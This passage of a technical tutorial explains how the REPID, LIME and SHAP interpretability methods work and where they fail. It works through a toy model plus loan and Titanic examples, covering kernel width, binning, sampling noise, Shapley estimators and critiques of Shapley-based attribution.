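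Their own method, REPID, searches for the rules directly. It subtracts each curve's mean and measures how far the curves in a group lie from the group's average. It then tries every split of the data on every other feature, keeps the one that reduces this variation most, and repeats this within each part, as a decision tree does. In the example, the centred x2 curves run from −2 to 2 or from 2 to −2, so their average squared distance from the flat average is 4. Splitting on x3 reduces it to 0, while splitting on x1 or x4 leaves it at 4. REPID would attribute the whole interaction to x3 and draw two PDPs, one rising by 4 and one falling by 4.

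Herbinger and colleagues applied REPID to a random forest that predicted survival on the Titanic. In the overall PDP, the predicted chance of survival fell until about age 20 and then levelled off. REPID split the ICE curves mainly by sex, passenger class and fare. For men in the middle and lower classes, the prediction dropped sharply between early childhood and the age of 20 to 30, while for women with expensive tickets it was high at every age. The splits removed 64% of the variation in the curves' shapes, and the regional curves still averaged over the rest.

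A method that chooses one split at a time can also miss interactions. If the model were x2·x3·x4, splitting on x3 or x4 alone would remove none of the variation in the x2 curves, and the search could stop before finding either feature.

REPID finds a different set of regions for each feature, which becomes confusing when the analyst studies several. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) extends REPID to GADGET, which finds one set of regions for several features together. GADGET also works with other kinds of effect curve that depend less on unrealistic rows. In one of the paper's examples, the effect of the hour of day on predicted bicycle rentals has a different shape on working days than on other days, which the overall PDP hides.

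More recently, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, look for regions where different explanation methods agree. In the example model, fixing x3 at +1 leaves x1 + 2·x2, which has no interaction for the methods to treat differently. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses the variation between local effects to decide where a model needs separate curves for a feature. It shows that the variation within a region equals the smallest average squared error a single curve can achieve there. For x2 in the example, that error is 4 with one curve for all rows and 0 with one curve for each value of x3.

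## Fitting a local surrogate with LIME

An ICE curve varies only one feature, so explaining Charlie's 60.1% with ICE takes ten plots, one for each feature. LIME changes many features at once and summarizes the results in the coefficients of a simple model, called a *surrogate*.

Ribeiro and colleagues give a procedure with five steps:

1. Choose an interpretable representation, meaning a set of components that a person can understand, such as the words of a text. The model's own inputs may be different.
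2. Create samples by randomly altering the instance's components.
3. Run the model on the samples.
4. Give each sample a weight that falls with its distance from the instance.
5. Fit a sparse linear model (one that uses only a few components) to the weighted predictions, and report its coefficients.

"Why Should I Trust You?" tested LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME's list of influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from the post's header and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts had the same headers, so the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem.

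### The objective

In symbols, LIME's explanation of an instance x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

G is the family of surrogates to choose from, here the linear models. L measures how badly a surrogate g matches the black box f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. LIME picks the surrogate with the lowest total. For linear surrogates, L is a weighted squared error:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))²

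The sum runs over the samples. Each sample has two forms, z for the black box and z′ for the surrogate. For text, z′ is a vector of ones and zeros showing which words are present. Each sample's weight is π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width.

Ω is zero if the surrogate uses at most K components and infinite otherwise, so K limits the length of the explanation. Finding the exact best set of K components takes too much computation, so Ribeiro and colleagues select K components with the Lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fit their coefficients by least squares.

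Some authors write the weight as exp(−D²/2w²), the form used below, instead of exp(−D²/σ²). The two are equal when σ = √2·w, so an analyst who copies a width from a paper should check which formula it belongs to.

### Tables, text and images

| Data | Component | How a sample differs from the instance |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A word | Some words are missing or replaced by a placeholder |
| Image | A superpixel (a patch of similar neighbouring pixels) | Some patches are grey or have an average colour |
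| Table | A column, or a range of values in it | Some columns have new values |

With text and images, LIME turns each component on or off, and the component's coefficient estimates how much its presence adds to the prediction. This requires no training data. In a table, a column such as age has no obvious "off" value, so LIME needs training data to generate replacement values. According to the LIME documentation's *lime package* page, it draws numerical features from a normal distribution with the column's mean and standard deviation, and categorical features according to how often each value occurs in the training data.

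The distance measure also varies. *Chapter 13 LIME and Neighborhood*, from a textbook by the SLDS statistics group at LMU Munich, notes that Ribeiro and colleagues recommend cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images. But the Python package defaults to cosine distance for images, with a kernel width of 0.25 and 1,000 samples.

The representation limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images as retro. No set of patches can explain that prediction, because the tone is a property of the whole image.

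### Slopes for the example model

Suppose LIME explains the example model f(x) = x1 + 2·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1, 1) by drawing samples from a standard normal distribution, weighting them by exp(−d²/2w²), and fitting a linear model with no penalty or binning. With many samples, the slopes have an exact solution.

Multiplying the sampling density by the weights gives another normal distribution. In each feature its mean is m = 1/(1 + w²), which lies between the data's mean of 0 and the instance's value of 1. This is a special case of a formula that Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived in the first theoretical analysis of LIME. The features remain independent, so each slope is the average effect of its feature over the weighted samples:

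- Raising x1 by one unit always adds 1, so its slope is 1.
- Raising x2 by one unit adds 2·x3. The weighted average of x3 is m, so the slope of x2 is 2m = 2/(1 + w²). The slope of x3 is the same by symmetry.
- Raising x4 adds nothing, so its slope is 0.

| Width w | Slope of x1 | Slope of x2 and x3 | Surrogate's prediction at the instance | Local R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.88 | 2.99 | 0.97 |
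| 0.5 | 1 | 1.60 | 2.92 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.62 | 2.04 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.38 | 0.23 |

The local R² is the share of the weighted variance in the predictions that the surrogate explains.

LIME ranks x2 and x3 ahead of x1 when the kernel width w is below 1, and behind x1 when w is above 1. The rankings differ because the kernels cover different regions, not because of a fitting error. A narrow kernel recovers the function's slope at the instance, which is 2 for x2. A wide kernel also includes samples where x3 is negative and raising x2 lowers the prediction, so the positive and negative effects of x2 partly cancel, as they did in the flat PDP.

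### What the default settings do

The LIME documentation gives a default width of 0.75·√d for tabular data, where d is the number of columns. With four columns the width is 1.5, which gives x1 a slope of 1 and x2 a slope of 0.62. An analyst who kept the default would conclude that x1 matters most to this prediction. According to SLDS LMU, the R version of LIME uses √d instead. That width is 2 here, which keeps x1 first and reduces the slope of x2 to 0.4.

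The hand calculation leaves out several of the package's other defaults:

- The package divides each numerical feature into quartile bins.
- It fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. The effect is negligible with the default 5,000 samples unless the width is small.
- It selects at most ten features, which would keep all four here.

The calculation does keep the default of centring the samples on the data's mean instead of on the instance.

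LIME also treats x1 to x4 as continuous, although they only take the values −1 and +1. If the analyst declares them categorical, LIME draws only those two values and the surrogate uses indicators for "same value as the instance". The coefficients are then 2 for x1 and 0.44 for x2 and x3 at w = 1.5, and 2 and 3.05 at w = 0.5. Sampling impossible values therefore does not explain the reversal.

The default is also much less local than the method's name suggests. When the features are binned or categorical, the squared distance is the number of features whose bin or value differs from the instance's. A sample that differs in all d features gets a weight of exp(−d/(2·0.5625·d)) = 0.41 for any d, so an applicant who shares no bin with Charlie counts 41% as much as one who shares every bin.

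### Binning

Binning makes the output easier to read, because the explanation can be that a loan amount between two figures lowered the score, but it also changes what the weights mean. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, interpret a LIME weight as the change in the outcome when a feature increases by one unit and the others stay fixed. With the default bins, the weight instead compares the outcome when the feature falls in the instance's bin with the outcome when it falls in any other bin.

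Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out the values that the coefficients of default tabular LIME approach as the number of samples grows. For a linear model, the limit for each feature is the model's coefficient times the difference between the feature's mean in the instance's bin and its average over the other bins.

Suppose a lender's model subtracts one point for every 1,000 borrowed, and loans are spread evenly from 0 to 8,000. LIME divides them into four bins with means of 1,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 7,000. For an applicant who wants 3,900, the bin mean is 3,000 and the other bins average 4,333, so LIME's weight for the loan amount is +1.33 points. For an applicant who wants 4,100, it is −1.33. The loans differ by only 200 and the model's penalty per 1,000 is constant, but the sign changes because 4,000 is a bin boundary.

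But instances that fall in the same bin for every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) describes a common measure of stability as the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input among similar instances. In the loan example, this measure would be about zero in the middle of a bin and very large next to a boundary.

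LIME can also give a coefficient of zero to a feature that the model uses. With five bins in the loan example, the coefficient for an applicant in the middle bin is exactly zero, because the other four bins also average 4,000. Garreau and von Luxburg produced this effect for a linear model with ten features, where going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

Their analysis also found that LIME gives a coefficient of zero, up to sampling noise, to any feature the model doesn't use. If the model is a sum of functions of single features, each coefficient depends only on its own feature's function. LIME does worse on decision trees. If a tree's prediction is high in one small region, LIME can give a feature a positive coefficient at an instance far from that region, where the prediction is flat, because the instance and the region share a bin for that feature.

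Theoretical work on text and images is less critical of LIME. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds that LIME gives meaningful explanations for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that for smooth models, the coefficient LIME assigns to an image patch resembles the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels. Integrated gradients is a method that adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference image to the image being explained.

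### How wide should the kernel be?

*Explaining the Explainer* shows that the kernel width can badly distort LIME's coefficients even when the black box is linear. The black box was 10·x1 − 10·x2, with eight unused features. At a width of 1, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two features have equally strong effects. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x2 disappeared. This analysis weighted samples by their actual distance from the instance. The package's default weights instead count only how many features fall in a different bin from the instance's. Garreau and von Luxburg later found that, under these weights, the width does not affect LIME's coefficients for a linear model.

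LIME's kernel width affects its explanations of nonlinear models. Researchers trained a kernel regression model on wine data and found that one feature's LIME coefficient changed sign as this width varied. When LIME bins the features, all the coefficients also shrink to zero as the width approaches zero. The researchers therefore recommend large widths and consider the default satisfactory.

That advice favours stability over locality. At a very large width, their formula makes a feature's coefficient proportional to the average prediction for samples in the instance's bin minus the average over all samples. This is close to reading a height off a PDP. For x2 in the example, the coefficient would be zero, which poorly describes a feature that can change this prediction by 4. Garreau and von Luxburg acknowledge in the earlier paper that there is no well-founded rule for choosing the width.

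### Differences between runs

LIME's samples are random, so two runs on the same instance give different coefficients. In the example, x2 and x3 have equal slopes, so which one gets the larger coefficient is random. This instability is harmless because the two features are tied. Instability is more serious when the noise is as large as the coefficients.

Narrow kernels make the noise worse because they give most samples almost no weight. A standard estimate of the equivalent number of equally weighted samples is (Σπ)²/Σπ². For 5,000 samples in the example, it gives about 3,070 at w = 1.5, 156 at w = 0.5, and 11 at w = 0.25, which is very few for fitting four slopes and an intercept. At w = 0.5, the slope of x2 is typically off by about 0.06, and that of the unused x4 by about 0.03. The estimate falls faster with more features because each one multiplies it by another factor below 1.

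*GLIME* (2023), which proposes a more stable version of LIME, proves an upper bound on the number of samples needed for a given accuracy when components are either on or off. The bound contains the factor exp(4/σ²), which is about 55 at σ = 1 and 8.9 million at σ = 0.5. Practical requirements are far lower than this worst-case bound, but it is consistent with the example.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured the noise in LIME's explanations of a random forest that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel ran LIME five times on each of 120 people, using 5,000 samples and no binning. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP. Some of the gap may come from KernelSHAP's use of more altered inputs, 60,000 in all (1,500 combinations of features, each with 40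 background rows).

Patel used the differences between runs as a noise floor, and counted only larger changes in an explanation as real. Few comparisons include this check. Salih and colleagues, for example, trained four classifiers to recognise people who had had a heart attack, and used LIME to explain each classifier's prediction for the same person. Body mass index counted towards a heart attack in one model and against it in the other three. The models may well differ in this way, but with only one explanation per model, the difference could also come from sampling noise.

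### Checking an explanation

An analyst can catch most of these problems with three inexpensive checks.

LIME's coefficients can vary with the random seed, so it helps to run it perhaps ten or twenty times with different seeds and report the mean and spread of each coefficient. If a coefficient's sign changes between runs, the explanation shouldn't mention its direction. Fixing the seed makes the output reproducible but hides this variation. It also helps to turn off feature selection for this check, since a feature near the cutoff may appear in one run and not in the next.

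An analyst can check how much the explanation depends on kernel width by recomputing it at several widths, such as from a quarter of the default to twice the default. In the example, x1 would have a slope of 1 and x4 a slope of 0 at every width, while the slope of x2 would always be positive but vary roughly ninefold between the narrowest and widest kernels in the table. The analyst could then report the slopes of x1 and x4 with confidence and give the slope of x2 only together with a width.

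A LIME explanation should include a measure of the surrogate's local fit, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of this kind. The package returns the surrogate's R² and its prediction for the instance. In the example at the default width, R² is 0.39 and the surrogate predicts 2.04, while the model predicts 3. The low R² and the gap between the predictions are both clear signs that a linear surrogate is missing some of the model's behavior.

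However, Patel found that LIME's R² stayed almost constant while its coefficients changed, so R² can't replace the other two checks. A bad fit also doesn't make every coefficient wrong, as the slope of x1 shows. Scoring the surrogate on fresh samples is a stricter test than scoring it on the samples used to fit it, because a surrogate fitted to few effective samples can match them by chance.

### Remedies

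In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) survey the many variants of LIME. They sort LIME's problems into locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency, and warn that fixing one can worsen another. For example, using more samples makes an explanation more stable but slower to compute. An analyst should therefore find out which problem is present before choosing a variant.

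The simplest way to reduce differences between runs is to use more samples. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows, and their experiments closely match the predicted values. The noise falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. Most tabular models run fast enough to make this practical. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 samples in under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one from an image network took about ten minutes.

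Drawing the samples where the weights are high is more efficient, which is the idea behind *GLIME*. In the example, LIME could sample directly from the weighted distribution, which has mean 1/(1 + w²) and variance w²/(1 + w²), and weight all samples equally. The slopes would approach the same values as before, but all 5,000 samples would count fully. At w = 0.5, the typical error in the slope of x2 would fall from about 0.06 to 0.02.

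More samples can't help when the coefficients converge to misleading values. If binning is the cause, the analyst can turn it off or make the bins narrower, as Garreau and von Luxburg suggest for cases where the instance's exact values matter. Without bins, the output is a slope instead of a statement about a range, and a slope is harder for a layperson to read.

The package can also centre the samples on the instance. With binning off, the weighted mean of x3 in the example is then 1 at every width, so the slope of x2 is always 2 and the surrogate's prediction is exactly 3. These values don't depend on the width because the most complicated term in the function is a product of two features. A more strongly curved function would still give different slopes at different widths. Centring can also place samples outside the range of the data. Around (1, 1, 1, 1), half of the sampled values of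 each feature would be above 1, where the example has no data.

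## Dividing a prediction among features with SHAP

SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the mean prediction among the features, so the features' SHAP values add up to that difference. In the example, the prediction is 3 above the mean, so they add up to 3. LIME's slopes, which are 1, 0.62, 0.62 and 0 at the default width, needn't add up to this difference. SHAP uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a group's earnings among its members.

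### The game of joining coalitions

Suppose any subset of a group of players, called a coalition, can work on a project. The value function v(S) gives the earnings of coalition S. When a player joins, the earnings change by that player's *marginal contribution*, which depends on who is already there. If two players earn 100 together and nothing alone, whoever joins second adds the whole 100. Shapley averaged each player's contributions over every order in which the players could join, so each of the two gets 50.

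For n players, the Shapley value of player i is

φ_i = (1/n!) · Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

The sum runs over all n! orders, and P is the set of players who joined before i. Many orders share the same P. Grouping them gives a sum over the coalitions S that don't contain i:

φ_i = Σ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies these four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(everyone) − v(no one).
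- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets zero.
- Linearity: if two games are added together, each player's shares in them are added too.

The proof, which Sarpong and Commey outline, also shows what makes up a Shapley value. Any game is a weighted sum of simple games. In each simple game, one particular group earns 1 when all its members are present. The dummy axiom gives players outside the group nothing, and symmetry and efficiency split the 1 equally among its members. By linearity, a player's Shapley value in the original game is the weighted sum of these shares. It therefore equals what the player earns alone plus an equal share of every interaction the player takes part in.

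### From players to features

Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already used Shapley values to explain individual predictions before 2017. Lundberg and Lee turned the idea into a general framework, in which the features are the players and the value of a coalition is the expected prediction when only its features are known:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

With no features known, this is the mean prediction. With all of them known, it is the instance's own prediction.

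Lundberg and Lee considered all explanations that consist of a base value plus one number for each feature present, a class that includes linear LIME. They proved that, for a given value function, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: local accuracy, meaning the base value and the feature numbers add up to the prediction; missingness, meaning a missing feature gets zero; and consistency, meaning a feature's attribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before. LIME's usual weights don't guarantee local accuracy, so its surrogate could predict 2.04 for an instance where the model predicts 3.

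Most models can't run on a partial row, so the analyst fills in the absent features from each row of the background data and averages the predictions. This average matches the formula above only if the absent features are independent of the known ones, as they are in the example.

### Attributions for the example model

Four features form 16 coalitions. Adding x4 never changes the value, so each line of the table covers two of them.

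| Known features (with or without x4) | v(S), all 16 rows as background | v(S), background row (−1, −1, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| x1 | 1 | 3 |
| x2 | 0 | −3 |
| x3 | 0 | −3 |
| x1, x2 | 1 | −1 |
| x1, x3 | 1 | −1 |
| x2, x3 | 2 | 1 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 3 | 3 |

With all rows as background, x1 adds 1 to every coalition, so its attribution is 1. Adding x2 changes nothing while x3 is unknown, because x3 is then equally likely to be −1 or +1 and their product averages zero. If x3 is already known, x2 adds 2. Since x3 comes before x2 in half of the orders, x2's attribution is 1, and the same reasoning gives x3 an attribution of 1. The four attributions are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which sum to 3.

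With the single background row, x1 adds 2 to the value of every coalition. x2 now lowers the value by 4 when added before x3 and raises it by 4 when added after it, so its average contribution is 0. The attributions are 2, 0, 0 and 0, which sum to 2.

### What each background asks

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) interpret SHAP values as answers to a contrastive question. With all rows as background, the question here is why the prediction is 3 rather than the average, 0. They warn that the average may be an outcome nobody would expect. In this example, no row has a prediction of 0; the only possible predictions are −3, −1, 1 and 3.

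With the single row as background, SHAP divides up the difference between the prediction of 3 and the model's prediction of 1 for (−1, −1, −1, −1). The two rows differ in x2 and x3, but the product x2·x3 is 1 in both, so x1 accounts for the whole difference. The model still uses x2 despite its SHAP value of zero, since changing x2 alone would lower this prediction by 4.

The attribution against all rows is the average of the 16 single-row attributions. For x2, the single-row attribution is 4 against the four rows with x2 = −1 and x3 = +1, and 0 against the other twelve, so the average is 1 even though no single row gives that value.

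A bank explaining a refusal might use only approved applicants as background, since the refused applicant probably wants to know how they differ from people who got a loan. Using every applicant would instead explain how the refused applicant's score differs from the average. The choice of background can also remove a feature from the explanation. If every background applicant has the same savings status as Charlie, filling in savings changes nothing, so its attribution is zero.

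The number of background rows also affects accuracy. With 100 rows drawn at random, the attribution of x2 in the example is typically off by about 0.17, because it averages a few 4s and many 0s. Evaluating more coalitions can't reduce this error.

### Sampling orders and coalitions

Each coalition requires one prediction per background row, so the example needs 16 × 16 = 256 predictions. For Charlie's ten features and 100 background rows, the exact calculation needs 102,400, which is feasible for a fast model. But 30 features form over a billion coalitions. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features, and beyond that the analyst has to estimate.

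*Permutation sampling* draws random orders of the features. For each order, it starts with no features present, adds them one at a time, and records how much the value changes at each step. Each order requires computing n + 1 coalition values and gives one marginal contribution for every feature. In the example, every order gives x1 a contribution of 1, but x2 gets either 0 or 2 depending on the order. After 100 orders, the estimate for x2 is typically off by 0.1, and halving that error takes 400 orders.

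*KernelSHAP*, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, is a weighted regression over coalitions. It chooses the attributions that minimise

Σ w(S)·[v(S) − φ_0 − Σ_{i in S} φ_i]²

with weights

w(S) = (n − 1)/(C(n, |S|)·|S|·(n − |S|))

C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The regression fixes the base value φ_0 at v(no features) and the total at v(all features). It is LIME's regression with a different kernel, which gives the most weight to coalitions with very few or nearly all of the features. With four features, the weights are 1/4 for coalitions of one or three features and 1/8 for coalitions of two.

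If the regression includes every coalition, its solution equals the Shapley values exactly, even when the linear fit is poor. In the example, the fitted line assigns the coalition {x2} a value of 1, while its true value is 0. If the regression includes only a sample of coalitions, its solution is an estimate of the Shapley values. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that the estimate's error is approximately normal in large samples and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. In their small test with four features, the predicted error was already accurate at 256 samples.

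*Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) describes another way to get an error bar for each attribution. The method never draws the same coalition twice and calculates the error with survey-sampling formulas. It is about as accurate as the R package shapr. An analyst without such a tool can instead run the estimator several times with different seeds, as with LIME.

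### Why pairing samples helps

Both estimators become much more accurate when they draw samples in opposite pairs. Permutation sampling can follow each order with its reverse, and KernelSHAP can follow each coalition with its complement, which contains the features that the coalition lacks. In the example, x2 comes after x3 in only one order of each pair, so its two contributions are 2 and 0, and their average is exactly 1.

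Mayer and Wüthrich prove that averaging over one feature order and its reverse gives the exact Shapley values if no interaction involves more than two features. Paired KernelSHAP is also exact for such models, once the sample is large enough for the regression to have a unique solution. For a three-way product such as x2·x3·x4 at (1, 1, 1, 1), one order and its reverse give 1/2 each to whichever of the three features come first and last in the order and 0 to the middle one, but the correct share is 1/3 each.

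*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why pairing works. Any value function is the sum of an even part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which has opposite signs for the two. The Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and pairing separates it from the even part. For the term 2·x2·x3, the odd part is 1 if both features are known, 0 if one is, and −1 if neither is. It rises by 1 with each known feature, so a linear regression fits it perfectly.

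### Newer estimators

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, change how often KernelSHAP draws coalitions of each size. With 30 features, the original weights select coalitions of one feature about eight times as often as coalitions of 15. Their version, Leverage SHAP, draws every size equally often. They prove an accuracy guarantee for a number of coalitions that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. In their experiments, its error was about half that of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) also finds a smaller sufficient sample for Leverage SHAP than for KernelSHAP, of order n·log²n against n·log⁴n for n features. These are upper bounds, so they don't show how many coalitions either method needs in practice.

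Most recent estimators fit a more flexible model than a linear one to the sampled coalitions. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to the regression, but with paired samples, two-way terms alone give the same estimates as plain KernelSHAP, so the extra terms help only from the third order upwards. RegressionMSR (2025) fits boosted trees to the coalition values and then corrects for the trees' errors. OddSHAP, proposed by Fumagalli and colleagues, uses boosted trees to find the important interactions and fits a regression to the odd part alone.

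Fumagalli and colleagues compared eleven estimators on eight problems, with roughly 100 coalitions per feature. The table gives the mean squared error of four estimators on three of the problems.

| Estimator | 30 features (Cancer) | 60 features (IL60) | 101 features (Crime) | Average rank, all eight problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00011 | 0.00013 | 2.7 | 5.62 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000032 | 0.000026 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
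| RegressionMSR | 0.00030 | 0.0000097 | 0.56 | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP | 0.0000042 | 0.0000016 | 0.13 | 1.50 |

The errors are in squared units of each model's output, so they are comparable only within a column. OddSHAP had the lowest error on all four problems with 60 or more features, but at least one other estimator had a lower error on each of the four smaller problems. With few features, paired KernelSHAP or paired permutation sampling is probably good enough, and the choice of background is likely to matter more than the choice of estimator.

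For neural networks, *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes bounds that provably contain the exact SHAP values. On the three largest tabular datasets for which it found exact values, KernelSHAP could not match that accuracy within the available memory. A single KernelSHAP run was much faster but did not indicate how large its error was.

### TreeSHAP

For decision trees, TreeSHAP avoids the need to sample coalitions. Its most common version, which *QuadraSHAP* (2026) calls path-dependent, follows the instance's branch wherever a tree splits on a known feature. Where the feature is unknown, it averages over both branches, weighting each by the share of training rows that took it. This version requires no background data. If a tree trained on the example's 16 rows splits on x1, x2 and x3 in turn, each split sends half of its rows down each branch, so TreeSHAP returns 1, 1, 1 and 0.

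The number of basic steps per instance grows with T·L·D², for T trees with L leaves each and a depth of D. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that is about 2.3 million steps. The result has no sampling error, but it is exact only for this value function. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) note in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that two trees that compute the same function can get different path-dependent explanations.

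Another version of TreeSHAP fills in absent features from background rows, as KernelSHAP does. It is slower, and *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) reports that the SHAP package limits it to 100 background rows. The paper's algorithm, Woodelf, processes the background only once, rather than once per instance, but part of its preparation grows as 3^D, where D is the tree depth. That is 729 at a depth of 6 and about 43 million at a depth of 16.

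Wettenstein and colleagues speed up the path-dependent version by turning the average over coalitions into an integral. They treat each of the other features as known with probability p, find a feature's expected contribution, and average it over p from 0 to 1. In the example, x2 contributes 2 if x3 is known, so its expected contribution is 2p, which averages 1. For a tree, the expected contribution is a polynomial in p, and evaluating it at eight fixed points gave the average as accurately as the computer's arithmetic allowed. On 12 benchmarks with XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, the method was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on a CPU. XGBoost has adopted the CPU version for the release after 3.2.0.

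### Averaging attributions into a global ranking

Analysts often compute SHAP values for every row and rank the features by their mean absolute attribution. In the example, with all rows as background, the attribution of x1 is x1 itself, and x2 and x3 each get x2·x3. These attributions are all −1 or +1, so the mean absolute attribution is 1 for each of these three features and 0 for the fourth.

The additive model x1 + x2 + x3 would get the same four numbers, so the averages don't show the interaction. They also don't show the direction of each effect. A plot of each row's attribution against the feature's value shows both. Every row with x2 = +1 has an attribution of +1 for x2 in the additive model, while in the example model half of those rows have +1 and half have −1.

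A rarely filled column, such as the one for other debtors, can also rank low. If it lowers the credit score by 30 points for 1% of applicants and does not interact with other columns, its mean absolute attribution is only about 0.6 points.

The ranking is specific to one model. Salih and colleagues computed it for each of the four heart-attack classifiers mentioned earlier, which had comparable accuracy. Body mass index ranked third in the boosted trees, seventh in the support vector machine, and last in the decision tree and the logistic regression. The ranking also doesn't use the true outcomes, so unlike PFI it can't show whether a feature helps the model predict correctly.

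A different approach defines a global game from the start. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) proposes two such games. In the first, a coalition's value is the variance across rows of the expected prediction when only the coalition's features are known. In the second, it is the reduction in the model's error from knowing those features. In the example, both games give the features 1, 2, 2 and 0, which sum to 5, the variance of the predictions. The values for the additive model would be 1, 1, 1 and 0. SAGE, a global method that Sarpong and Commey describe, also divides the reduction in error among the features.

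### What the axioms leave open

The main argument for SHAP is that its attributions are the only ones that satisfy the axioms. Kumar and colleagues object that this is true only once a value function is chosen, and the axioms don't determine that choice. In the example, the attributions 1, 1, 1, 0 and 2, 0, 0, 0 both satisfy all four axioms, each for a different background.

The analyst also chooses which columns count as players. Suppose the data contain an exact copy of x3, and the analyst fills in absent features with values consistent with the known ones, so knowing either copy is as good as knowing both. The attribution of x2 then rises from 1 to 1.33, while x3 and its copy get 0.33 each. Together they get 0.67, down from the 1 that x3 got alone, even though the model hasn't changed.

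Sarpong and Commey respond by asking researchers to report such choices along with the numbers. This seems sufficient as long as the analyst can defend the background as the right comparison. But it means giving up the claim that the mathematics alone determines the correct explanation.

Kumar and colleagues also question linearity, which they call additivity, because adding two games has little meaning outside mathematics. Without this axiom, a rule could give dummies zero and split the rest equally. For the model 10·x1 + x2 at (1, 1), with both features averaging zero, that rule would give each feature 5.5, while the Shapley values are 10 and 1. Linearity is therefore useful for additive models, but Kumar and colleagues object that Shapley values are just as uninformative for products as the equal split is here. If x2 and x3 are independent features with a mean of zero, 2·x2·x3 is always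 split equally between them. At x2 = 10 and x3 = 0.1, each gets 1, even though raising x3 by one unit would add 20 to the prediction and raising x2 by one unit would add only 0.2.

One reply is that the equal split is reasonable for dividing credit, since the expected product is zero unless both features are known. Sensitivity to small changes is a separate question, and LIME's slopes or an ICE curve are better suited to measuring it. An analyst can also report *Shapley interaction values*, which assign an amount to each pair of features. For the example instance with all rows as background, the value is 2 for the pair x2 and x3 and 0 for every other pair. XGBoost can compute these values for tree models.

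Attributions are also a poor guide to which features to change. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the prediction is 2 and the mean prediction is 0, so the attribution of x is +2. The prediction is already at its maximum, so raising x further would lower it, though someone might take the positive attribution as a reason to raise x.

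The evidence on how people understand SHAP is mixed. Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit for the output of simple models. In one, a sickness score was 5 with either fever or cough alone but 2 with both. For the score of 2, people's answers were much closer to SHAP's than to LIME's. However, Shapley designed his rule for dividing credit, and the participants knew how the score worked. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. They also cite an experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped users judge whether predictions were correct.

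### Credit for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva criticize Shapley values more directly in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They show that even Shapley values computed exactly, without sampling error, can give credit to features that are irrelevant to a prediction, give zero to relevant ones, or do both for the same prediction.

Their argument depends on what "relevant" means. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), a follow-up, calls a feature relevant if it appears in at least one irreducible rule that explains the prediction. A rule is a set of the instance's feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and it is irreducible if dropping any value would break that guarantee. In the example, x1 = x2 = x3 = 1 is the only such rule for a prediction of 3, so all three features are relevant.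 With the background row (−1, −1, −1, −1), SHAP gives zero to two of them.

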